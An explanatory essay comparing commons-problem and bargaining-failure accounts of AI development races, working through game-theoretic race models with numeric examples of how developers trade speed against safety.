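# AI races and shared resources as commons problems, compared with bargaining explanations of conflict

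## What makes a commons problem and what makes a bargaining failure

Companies and governments are racing to develop artificial intelligence, and they compete for the chips, electricity, data and skilled people they need to do it quickly. Many researchers worry that this race will push developers to cut back on testing and safeguards, or push states into open conflict. They explain these dangers as commons problems or as bargaining failures, two ideas that developed in different parts of social science.

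One family of explanations comes from the study of shared resources. A commons problem is the overuse of a resource that many people share, such as a fishery, or the undersupply of something that benefits them all, such as clean air. It arises when people free-ride, benefiting from others' restraint or contributions without bearing a share of the cost. On this view, an AI race erodes something every developer needs, such as the world's safety from a catastrophic accident, while each developer leaves it to the others to slow down.

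Bargaining explanations come from the study of war. A bargaining failure is a costly conflict that occurs even though there was a settlement all parties would have preferred. On this view, the danger in an AI race is that rivals cannot agree on who will hold power once the technology matures, or that they agree but cannot trust the agreement to last.

It matters whether a problem is a commons problem or a bargaining failure because the remedies differ. Catch limits, inspections and fines can save a fishery, but similar measures do much less for two states if each suspects that the other will soon be strong enough to ignore the inspectors.

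### Rival and excludable goods

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, as when one boat's catch leaves fewer fish for other boats. It is excludable if someone can keep out people who have not paid or do not have permission.

| | Easy to exclude users | Hard to exclude users |
|---|---|---|
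| Rival | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater, forests |
| Not rival | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs | Public goods: national defence, weather forecasts |

Free-riding is a problem for goods that people can't easily be kept from using. People take too much from a common-pool resource and contribute too little to a public good. A private good can be scarce and fiercely contested without creating a commons problem, because a price or a property right settles who gets it.

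Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, political scientists who studied how communities run shared resources, treated excludability and rivalry as matters of degree. According to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022), both properties also depend on the technology and institutions of the time, so a good's classification can change. A new device for shutting out non-payers, for example, can curb free-riding. Similarly, almost no other laboratory can use a training method while its inventor keeps it secret, but any laboratory can use it once it is published.

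Some writers now also call AI safety a public good, as in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025). The term fits catastrophe prevention very well, since nobody can exclude a country from the benefit. It fits product reliability less well, because a company can charge its customers for it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theorists describe choices over such goods with payoff tables. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets the reward, R. If both defect, each gets the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the "sucker" payoff, S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) defines the game by the order T > R > P > S.

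Because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect and collect P, although both prefer R. Trust does not help in a single round, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still does best by defecting. A social dilemma is any situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, but all are worse off when nobody cooperates than when everyone does.

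In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, R is the highest payoff. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's example, a stag hunted together is worth 4 to each, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Each will cooperate if the other does, but may not be confident that the other will. If a hunter thinks the partner will turn up with probability p, hunting the stag is worth 4p on average, which is more than the hare's 3 only when p is above three quarters. Cooperation can be much harder in larger groups. If one polluter is enough to spoil a lake, and each of ten neighbours independently has an even chance of not polluting, the chance that all ten keep it clean is below one in a thousand.

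In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) calls T − R greed and P − S fear. Both motives drive defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but only fear does in the assurance game. Clifton counts both games as social dilemmas, a wider usage than the one above. The narrower usage separates the assurance game, which reassurance and good information can solve, from the one-round prisoner's dilemma, which needs a change in the payoffs.

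### Three developers in a race

Suppose three AI developers each gain 4 by racing, and each racer adds risk that lowers every developer's payoff by 2, including its own. Each entry below is one developer's total payoff.

| | Neither rival races | One rival races | Both rivals race |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| It races | +2 | 0 | −2 |

A developer that races gains 4 and does 6 units of damage, 2 to itself and 2 to each of its two rivals. The 4 units that fall on its rivals are the hazard externality. Each developer does 2 better by racing than by holding back, whatever the other two do, so all three race. Each then ends at −2, a gain of 4 minus 2 for the risk created by each of the three racers, whereas each would have ended at 0 if all had held back.

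A fine of 3 for racing would end the race, because it makes racing worse than restraint whatever the other developers do. Once the fine is in force, nobody has to pay it. A developer would also stop without any agreement if it believed that the risk from its own racing lowered its payoff by 5 rather than 2. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on how much of the risk each developer thinks it bears itself.

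Repetition can also help. Suppose the three developers play repeatedly, with the same chance of another round each time, and all of them race forever once any of them has raced. A developer that races first gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so holding back is the better policy if the chance of another round is at least one half. This requires that the developers can see one another's conduct and that no single round decides everything.

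The example also assumes that a racer harms its rivals only by making them less safe. If each racer also seizes 1 from every developer that holds back, a lone racer ends at +4 and each of the others at −3, which is worse than the −2 they would get if everyone raced. Racing now beats restraint by 4 in every column, and a fine of 3 no longer stops it. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits the philosopher Philip Pettit with drawing attention to such dilemmas, in which a defector can leave the cooperators worse off than if everyone defected. His leading case is disarmament, where the one party that keeps its weapons can subjugate the rest. These cases are still social dilemmas, but each party also fears another's power.

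### Two parties who divide ten

Suppose two parties must divide 10. If they fight, each has a one-half chance of winning everything, and each loses 1 by fighting. The expected value of a fight to each is therefore ½ × 10 − 1 = 4. Any split that gives each party more than 4 is better for both than fighting, and if one party gets exactly 4, it does as well as it would by fighting.

Clifton writes a party's value of fighting as pd − c, where d is the value of the prize, p is the party's chance of winning and c is the cost of war to each side. Both sides would accept a settlement that gives that party between pd − c and pd + c. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined costs, and the range shifts up as the party's chance of winning rises. If the prize is worth 10 and war costs each side 1, a party with a 0.7 chance of winning would get between 6 and 8 in such a settlement.

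War destroys 2 units of value that the parties could have kept, so it needs explaining. Clifton follows the political scientist James Fearon, who gave the three standard explanations.

Private information can leave no division that both sides prefer to fighting. If each side has its own reasons to think it would win with probability 0.7, each expects 6 from a fight, and no division of 10 gives 6 to both. Each side gains by exaggerating its strength, which makes it hard for them to resolve the disagreement by comparing what they know.

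A commitment problem is the inability to promise credibly not to exploit a future advantage. Suppose the parties settle on 5 each, and both know that one side's chance of winning will soon rise to 0.8. A fight will then be worth 7 to that side, so it can reopen the settlement and leave the other with at most 3. Fighting today is worth 4 to the declining side, so it attacks now, which is called a preventive war. Both would have preferred a lasting split at 5, but the rising side could not bind itself to one.

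Clifton, following another political scientist, Robert Powell, argues that two sides can compromise even over an indivisible prize, such as a holy city or a throne, by holding a lottery with the same odds as the war. Each side can expect 5 on average from the lottery but only 4 from a war, so Clifton considers private information and commitment more plausible explanations of conflict than indivisible stakes. But the lottery has a commitment problem too, because the loser gets nothing and could still expect 4 from a war. It works only if something holds the loser to the result.

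### Four questions for telling them apart

The definitions yield a test that anyone can put to a particular case.

1. Is use rival?
2. Can anyone exclude users?
3. Does one party's restraint benefit the others, who would still rather not restrain themselves?
4. Would enforcing agreed conduct cure the problem, or is the quarrel over who gains power?

The first two questions identify the kind of good involved. The question about restraint tests for free-riding. If one party's restraint doesn't benefit the others, the parties are competing. If each would willingly hold back once the others did, they are in an assurance game. The question about enforcement tests for a bargaining problem.

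| | Three developers in a race | Two parties dividing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Is use rival? | No. One developer's safety from catastrophe leaves no less for the others | Yes. Each unit goes to one side only |
| Can anyone exclude users? | No | Yes, once a settlement holds |
| Does restraint benefit others who would rather not restrain themselves? | Yes. Holding back spares each rival 2 | No. A concession gives the other side exactly what it costs |
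| Enforcement, or a quarrel over power? | A fine above 2 cures it | The quarrel is over shares, and shares follow strength |

The question about enforcement is the hardest to answer, because a strong enough enforcer could also guarantee a split of the ten. But the two cases need different enforcers. The three developers need someone who can see who is racing and charge them for it, and all three gain by submitting. Two rivals whose relative strength is shifting need someone who can still bind the stronger one after it has grown strong, when it will have a strong reason to leave the arrangement. A real case can easily contain both problems. In the version of the race where a lone racer seizes something from the others, a speed limit that everyone obeys removes the extra risk, but the developers may still disagree over whether the limit locks in one developer's lead.

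### Who puts which problem at the centre

Much of the AI literature begins with collective action, the study of how people with different interests achieve something together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat responsible development as a collective action problem among companies, and *In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) applies the same perspective to international governance.

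Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed this work in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They mainly distinguish situations where individual and collective interests converge, such as the choice of a common technical platform, from those where they diverge, such as a hostile race. They also ask whether the goods are excludable or rival, and whether the outcome depends on a single actor or on the combined efforts of many. In their account, races may bring useful systems sooner, but become dangerous when a developer's interest in speed diverges from the general interest in safety. They consider government regulation, private markets and self-organised communities as remedies, but expect none of these to cover every case alone.

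The term "collective action" covers a wide range of problems in this literature. De Neufville (2021), in his own summary of the review, lists three things that require it: agreeing on rules and standards, ensuring that AI benefits people broadly, and avoiding competition or conflict that could make AI unsafe. The list therefore includes both struggles for power and inadequate testing. The textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* similarly covers both theories of international conflict and the game theory of self-interest. This breadth is fine in a survey, but it makes choosing a remedy harder because fines and markets depend on an authority or a property right that rivals for power may not accept.

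The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, puts more emphasis on bargaining. Clifton's 2020 agenda lists social dilemmas among the failures of cooperation, along with destructive conflict and coercion, but much of it concerns credible commitments and peaceful bargaining. The organisation's *Research Overview* describes the agenda as still influential, above all on its work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

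Torges makes the case most directly in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, where he expects bargaining failures to persist even if every AI system does what its developer wants. The American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe in 1962, yet they came close to one in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Torges also describes a failure outside Fearon's three reasons, in which the parties have different ideas of an acceptable deal. In the division of ten, suppose both sides know the odds and neither is gaining strength, but each has committed to refusing anything below 5.5. Each demand lies within the range from 4 to 6, but together they exceed ten, so the two sides fight. A party might make such a commitment to avoid exploitation, and an AI system might acquire one in training.

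Torges's evidence that separately trained systems would clash in this way is an analogy with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other may reject it, which usually leaves both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students mostly fell between 42 and 48 percent, compared with 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. Other studies found less cooperation between cultures than within them, but Torges calls this weak evidence because distrust of strangers would also explain it.

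He argues that once two developers have agreed to make their systems compatible, neither can free-ride, because departing from the agreement hurts both. That conclusion depends on his model's assumption that coordination takes almost no effort. If compatibility took months of work from whichever developer had to adapt, each would have a reason to leave the adapting to the other, and the bargaining problem would include a free-riding problem.

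## Race models in which each developer chooses its safety level once

The three-developer example assumed that racing was worth 4 to each developer. Game theorists have also built models that derive this gain from how the race works. In these models, a developer that spends less on safety is more likely to finish first, and the first to finish wins a large prize. In the simplest models, each developer chooses its safety level once and can't revise it after seeing what its rivals do.

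### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a four-step race among teams that each want to build the first powerful AI system.

1. Chance gives each team a capability, c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
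3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI.
4. The AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

Precautions therefore slow a team down, and only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. When the maximum µ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team can gain by taking fewer precautions, but when it is small, a weak team can win by being reckless.

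In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. They call e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 know neither their own capability nor the other's, and both choose a safety level of 0.5, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, and a win is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains 0.005. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so these choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team gains by changing its safety level alone.

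The chance of disaster at this equilibrium is 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen total safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.5. But total safety is not an equilibrium, because a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 gains about 0.01 and loses only 0.005.

With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en) when µ is below en, and 1 otherwise. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for a few cases.

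| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous. A team's own low safety can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and with five teams it wins only a fifth of the time. Yet a small cut in safety improves its odds by as much as it does with fewer teams. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams cut safety, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

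Lower enmity reduces the danger because it shrinks the difference between winning and losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

Surprisingly, the race in this model is more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities or one another's. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning except by taking risks. When everyone knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it runs a 70 percent risk of disaster.

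This is an argument for keeping capabilities secret, but not safety practices. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that the race is static, so teams have no chance to observe a rival's conduct. In a longer race, teams could see one another slow down and slow down in response.

### Splitting resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides a budget between speed and safety. Resources spent on speed raise its chance of reaching AGI first, while resources spent on safety lower the risk of catastrophe but slow the firm down.

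When a fixed pool of resources is spread across more firms, more of it goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Because the total is fixed, the extra danger comes entirely from how the firms divide their resources between speed and safety. A single firm gains from speed only by getting AGI sooner, but a firm with rivals also improves its chance of getting it first.

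Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

For example, suppose success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a catastrophe would cost every firm 20 and has a 40 percent chance of happening. These numbers are invented. A firm certain to win would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so it would prefer that nobody build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, staying out is worth −8, while entering with an even chance of winning is worth −5.

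When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. It is also safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more dangerous if there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only a few firms. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and supporting the remaining firms so that they have the resources for both speed and safety.

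According to UChicago Harris, the model implies that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. Commitment also helps both teams in Armstrong and colleagues' first two-team case. If one team could bind itself to total safety, the other's best reply would be a safety level of about 0.82. The chance of disaster would fall from 50 to about 12 percent, and expected payoffs would rise from 0.25 to about 0.33 for the committed team and 0.54 for its rival. The commitment has to be binding, because the committed team would do even better by breaking it.

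These results depend on a very large reward for being first and on a trade-off between speed and safety. Research that made systems both safer and more capable would weaken the trade-off. Firms in these models also race at a loss only because they believe others will build AGI anyway, so this result would not apply to a firm whose withdrawal could stop AGI development.

### Reciprocity when the prize is near or distant

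The firms in these models work out their best choice. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues instead assume that developers copy whoever is doing well, but occasionally make mistakes or experiment, so successful strategies spread through a population.

Two developers race through W steps towards a prize, B. They also earn a smaller benefit, b, in each round. A safe developer pays a cost and completes one step per round, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and completes more, for instance 1.5. An unsafe developer risks a disaster that wipes out its own payoff, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which it skips precautions. Monitors may also catch an unsafe developer, which then loses that round's benefit.

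Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the other developer's choice in the previous round. Conditional safety is a form of reciprocity, milder than the threat to race forever in the example of three developers.

Reciprocity does little to encourage safety when the prize is near. With W = 100 and B = 10,000, the prize is worth 100 per step, compared with a benefit of 4 per round. A conditionally safe developer falls behind an unsafe one in the first round and never catches up, so it loses the prize.

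The table gives the payoffs per round, in units of B/W, when only the prize matters. Unsafe developers move at 1.5 times the safe speed, and p is the probability of disaster for a developer that is always unsafe.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 1.5 × (1 − p) | 0.75 × (1 − p) |

If p is above 0.33, both developers do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe. But if p is below 0.67, each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 0.33 and 0.67.

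When p is above 0.67, the race becomes an assurance game, since being safe is the best reply to a safe rival. Unsafe developers still take over the population until p reaches 0.78, because a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival and so does worse on average than an unsafe developer when rivals are an even mix of both types. In simulations by Han and colleagues, 81 percent of developers were always unsafe when p was 0.75, and almost none were when p was 0.9. The dangerous range widens with more than two teams, because a larger group is more likely to include a reckless developer who takes the prize.

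Reciprocity works much better when the prize is distant. If W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, so the benefit in each round matters far more and a poor first round does little harm. With the same disaster risk of 0.75, always-unsafe developers made up only 13 and 20 percent of the population in two of the paper's examples. Unconditional safety did best when monitors usually caught unsafe work, and conditional safety did best when they often missed it.

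Han and colleagues conclude that outside rewards and sanctions are needed when the prize can be won soon, and that announcing AGI as imminent could itself make developers less careful. *Both eyes open* (2023) extends the model by adding regulators that try to slow down the unsafe companies they catch, to reduce their speed advantage.

Copying describes hundreds of firms reasonably well, but it is less convincing for a handful of laboratories that plan years ahead and study one another closely. The distinction between near and distant prizes doesn't depend on copying, though, because a developer gains little from retaliating once the race is over. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports tests of people and language models in a related race game.

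### Why ordinary incentives may be too weak

Many industries reward speed without racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, give pharmaceuticals as an example. They think the most plausible explanation is that customers, courts and regulators make established industries bear more of the cost of their own failures. They expect pressure from all three to be weaker for AI.

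Customers can avoid unsafe products only if they can recognise them. Even engineers struggle to interpret neural networks, and relying on accidents after release to reveal failures is dangerous because the failures may be irreversible.

Liability works best when a court can trace a harm to one company that can afford to pay for it. AI may instead do diffuse damage that no single company clearly caused, such as reducing trust in online sources. A catastrophe could also cost more than any company or insurer could cover, which gives a company little financial reason to worry about losses it couldn't pay for.

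Regulators need detailed technical knowledge that they may lack, and companies can move to countries with looser rules. Askell and colleagues were writing in 2019, when there was little regulation aimed specifically at AI. They add that a sudden leap in capability would weaken markets and courts further, because a company far enough ahead could seize resources or undermine competitors before either could respond.

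They then ask when companies will cooperate anyway. Let a be a company's payoff if both companies develop responsibly, b its payoff if it alone does, c its payoff if only its rival does, and d its payoff if neither does. If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The five factors that help companies cooperate come from this inequality:

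- high trust, which is a higher p
- shared upside, which is a higher a
- low exposure, which is a smaller loss from cooperating alone, and so a higher b
- low advantage, which is a lower c
- shared downside, which is a lower d

Suppose two companies each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. A company's payoff is 5 if both do, 0 if only it does, 4 if only the other does, and 2 if neither does. It does better by developing responsibly if the probability that the other company will do so is above two thirds. A fine of 1 for irresponsible development lowers that threshold to one third. But if there is no fine and the payoff of 4 rises to 6, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by developing irresponsibly even if it trusts the other to be responsible.

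Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on the first company to market having at least a moderate advantage, and that late entrants often do better. They also treat cooperation as all or nothing, although companies can invest in safety to different degrees or neglect it unintentionally, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

### Do private and social interests really diverge?

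The main objection to this view is that developers' interests may already be close to society's. Slowing AI harms many people by delaying medical advances and slowing economic growth. Politicians who restrict chip exports or impose tariffs can get the credit, while the delay affects the whole world. Developers would also lose a lot in a catastrophe, so they may already have enough reason to be careful.

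Race models explain fairly well why developers who would suffer from a disaster themselves may still take too much risk if they also fear losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster leaves every team with a payoff of 0, including the one that caused it, yet teams still cut corners. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), players choose restrictions on a technology before using it to compete. If recklessness gives a large enough advantage, they choose dangerously loose restrictions even when they all value winning much less than avoiding ruin.

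But the answer depends on the size of the prize. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose total safety when e = 0, and also when e = 0.5 in the two-team case with µ = 1 if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which has a similar measure of the winner's advantage, self-interest can even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Private and collective interests therefore diverge in these models only if losing is much worse than sharing in someone else's success, cutting corners gives a real advantage, and the race is close enough for that advantage to matter.

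They do less to answer the point about losses from delay. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an AI has the same value whenever it arrives, so waiting loses nothing. Adding benefits from speed can reverse the conclusion. In the example of three developers, if each racer's speed also gave each rival 2 in earlier benefits, this would cancel the harm to the rivals, and the group would be better off if everyone raced.

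Han and colleagues allow for benefits from speed. In the example above, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group when the probability of disaster is below a third, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then do harm. But they count only the developers' gains and losses. If a disaster also hurt the public, precautions would become worthwhile at a lower probability of disaster.

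The objection also implies that developers wouldn't want everyone to slow down together, but there is some evidence that they would. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that he would prefer that. Such statements are easy to make, and a company that favours common rules may also expect them to burden its rivals more. But these statements are what we would expect from companies in a social dilemma.

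The models give good reason to think competition can push developers below the level of safety they would choose together. They don't establish that AI is advancing too fast for society as a whole, because that depends on how large the risks are compared with the benefits of speed.

### A social dilemma with a contest inside it

The four questions get different answers for the two things at stake in the race.

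| | Safety from disaster | The prize for finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| Is use rival? | No. One developer's safety leaves no less for the others | Yes. Only one developer finishes first |
| Can anyone exclude users? | No | Yes. The winner can keep most of the gains |
| Does restraint benefit others who would rather not restrain themselves? | Yes, if they would share in a rival's success | One developer's restraint raises the others' odds by as much as it lowers its own |
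| Enforcement, or a quarrel over power? | A safety rule that binds everyone cures it | A safety rule leaves open who should win |

The payoffs form a social dilemma, since two teams that would each get 0.5 by being fully safe end up with 0.25. The contest for the prize can produce this dilemma without any free-riding on safety. When e = 1, a losing team gets 0 whether the winner's AI works or causes a disaster, so one team's recklessness harms the other only by reducing its chance of winning. The same is true in Han and colleagues' model, where a disaster destroys only the unsafe developer's payoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures the effects of the contest and of free-riding separately in a model where developers share the risk over time.

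Enforcement works unusually well in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the most capable team wins at every equilibrium they describe. A rule requiring total safety would remove the danger without changing the winner, so no team would lose by accepting it. A real developer that is behind might be catching up because it skips tests, so it would have good reason to refuse such a rule. The models also leave out side payments, threats and attacks, so they can't show what happens when rivals fight over the terms of a safety rule or over the power the winner would hold.

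## Race models in which all developers share the risk of catastrophe

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster affects all teams, but the teams can't react to one another. Han and colleagues let developers react to one another but don't include a shared disaster. Several newer models combine a shared disaster with a race that unfolds over time, which helps show when fear of that disaster is enough to restrain rivals.

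### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g that is less than 1. A firm at full speed therefore eventually passes the threshold, while a firm at the threshold can stay level with it by moving at speed g, which is called pacing.

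The danger depends on D, the distance between the more capable firm and the safety threshold. The hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster arrives, is

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0.

λ₀ is a jump in risk when a firm crosses the threshold, and φ(D) is any further risk from moving beyond it. A pause doesn't remove the risk immediately, because a system past the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

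A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α > β > 0.

A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger, both firms earn more when they advance equally. The firms ignore any harm a disaster does to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms accounted for some of this harm.

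Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.3, β is 0.2, g is 0.5, and the hazard λ is constant past the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by about 10 percent a year. If both pace, their profits grow half as fast, but they run no risk. Racing therefore adds 0.05 a year to growth, so two tied firms at the threshold jointly prefer pacing when the hazard is at least 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster each year. In general, they prefer pacing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

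### When racing and pacing are both stable

Even if both firms would prefer that they both slow down, they may not do so. If two firms are tied and only one slows down, it falls behind without reducing the danger, because the more capable firm determines the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. They compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always moves at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, firms tied at the threshold move at speed g. If one firm is ahead, the laggard races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best time to stop and wait for the laggard.

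The table continues the example, assuming that the firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. The values are multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

| Hazard past the threshold, per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5.0 | 5.6 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 2.9 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is below 0.05, both firms do better by racing, so they aren't in a social dilemma, though the race may still be terrible for everyone else.

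Pacing becomes an equilibrium as soon as the firms jointly prefer it, because a firm that breaks away from the threshold causes its rival to race too and ends up with 4 instead of 5. But racing also remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 in the example. When the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.15, the firms are in an assurance game and can get stuck in a race that neither wants.

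The upper limit comes from a leader's choice when its rival always races. If the leader slows to speed g for a short time, it avoids the hazard during that time but ends up with less capability, which lowers all its later profits. The loss is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per unit of time spent at speed g, so the leader gains from slowing down only if the hazard is higher than 0.15.

The range of hazards in which the firms can get stuck has a width of (1 − g)β, which would be zero if a rival's progress did not reduce a firm's profits. The firms share the risk of disaster throughout, so their rivalry over profits is what traps them in the race.

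Even firms that want to pace may start too late. With a hazard of 0.1, two tied firms that are already past the threshold would pause if safety needed less than about 1.8 years to catch up. If it needed longer, they would race, because they would lose too much growth during the wait while the danger continued.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits would fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and pacing would be the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.1. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

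### Hidden capabilities

Pacing works in this model because each firm can see when the other speeds up and can respond. Real companies often use unreleased models internally, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A rival sees the capability only when the firm deploys it.

A firm can now race in secret for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that the rival can't close. In the example, with a hazard of 0.1, pacing survives any lag up to about 3.1 years. With a hazard of 0.06, it survives only about six months. With a hazard above 0.15, it survives any lag, and racing together remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

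When the lag is too long, the assurance game becomes a social dilemma. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but each gains by racing secretly. The remedy is to shorten the time during which a firm can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, for instance from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do.

Faster detection isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can't restart once they have stopped. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If this suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster. If it is moderate, speeding up detection can make things worse at first, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, and so free-rides. Very fast detection solves the problem, since a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow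 almost immediately.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan tries to measure how much of a race comes from the hazard externality and how much from the contest for the prize. The model follows three laboratories from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three would have earned. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

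When the three laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06 percent, which is close to a pause. The same progress would then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent. If the rule could delay progress by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

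These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The common rule ignores the benefits of faster AI to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone except the laboratories.

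Let V be the fall in total hazard if all three laboratories took one month longer. A laboratory that delays alone achieves only a third of V. Delaying a month lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the payoff arrives later, and by another 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize get worse. It will accept the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means V must be at least 8.25 percent. Under a common rule, all three slow down together and nobody's odds change, so the delay is worthwhile if V is at least 0.25 percent.

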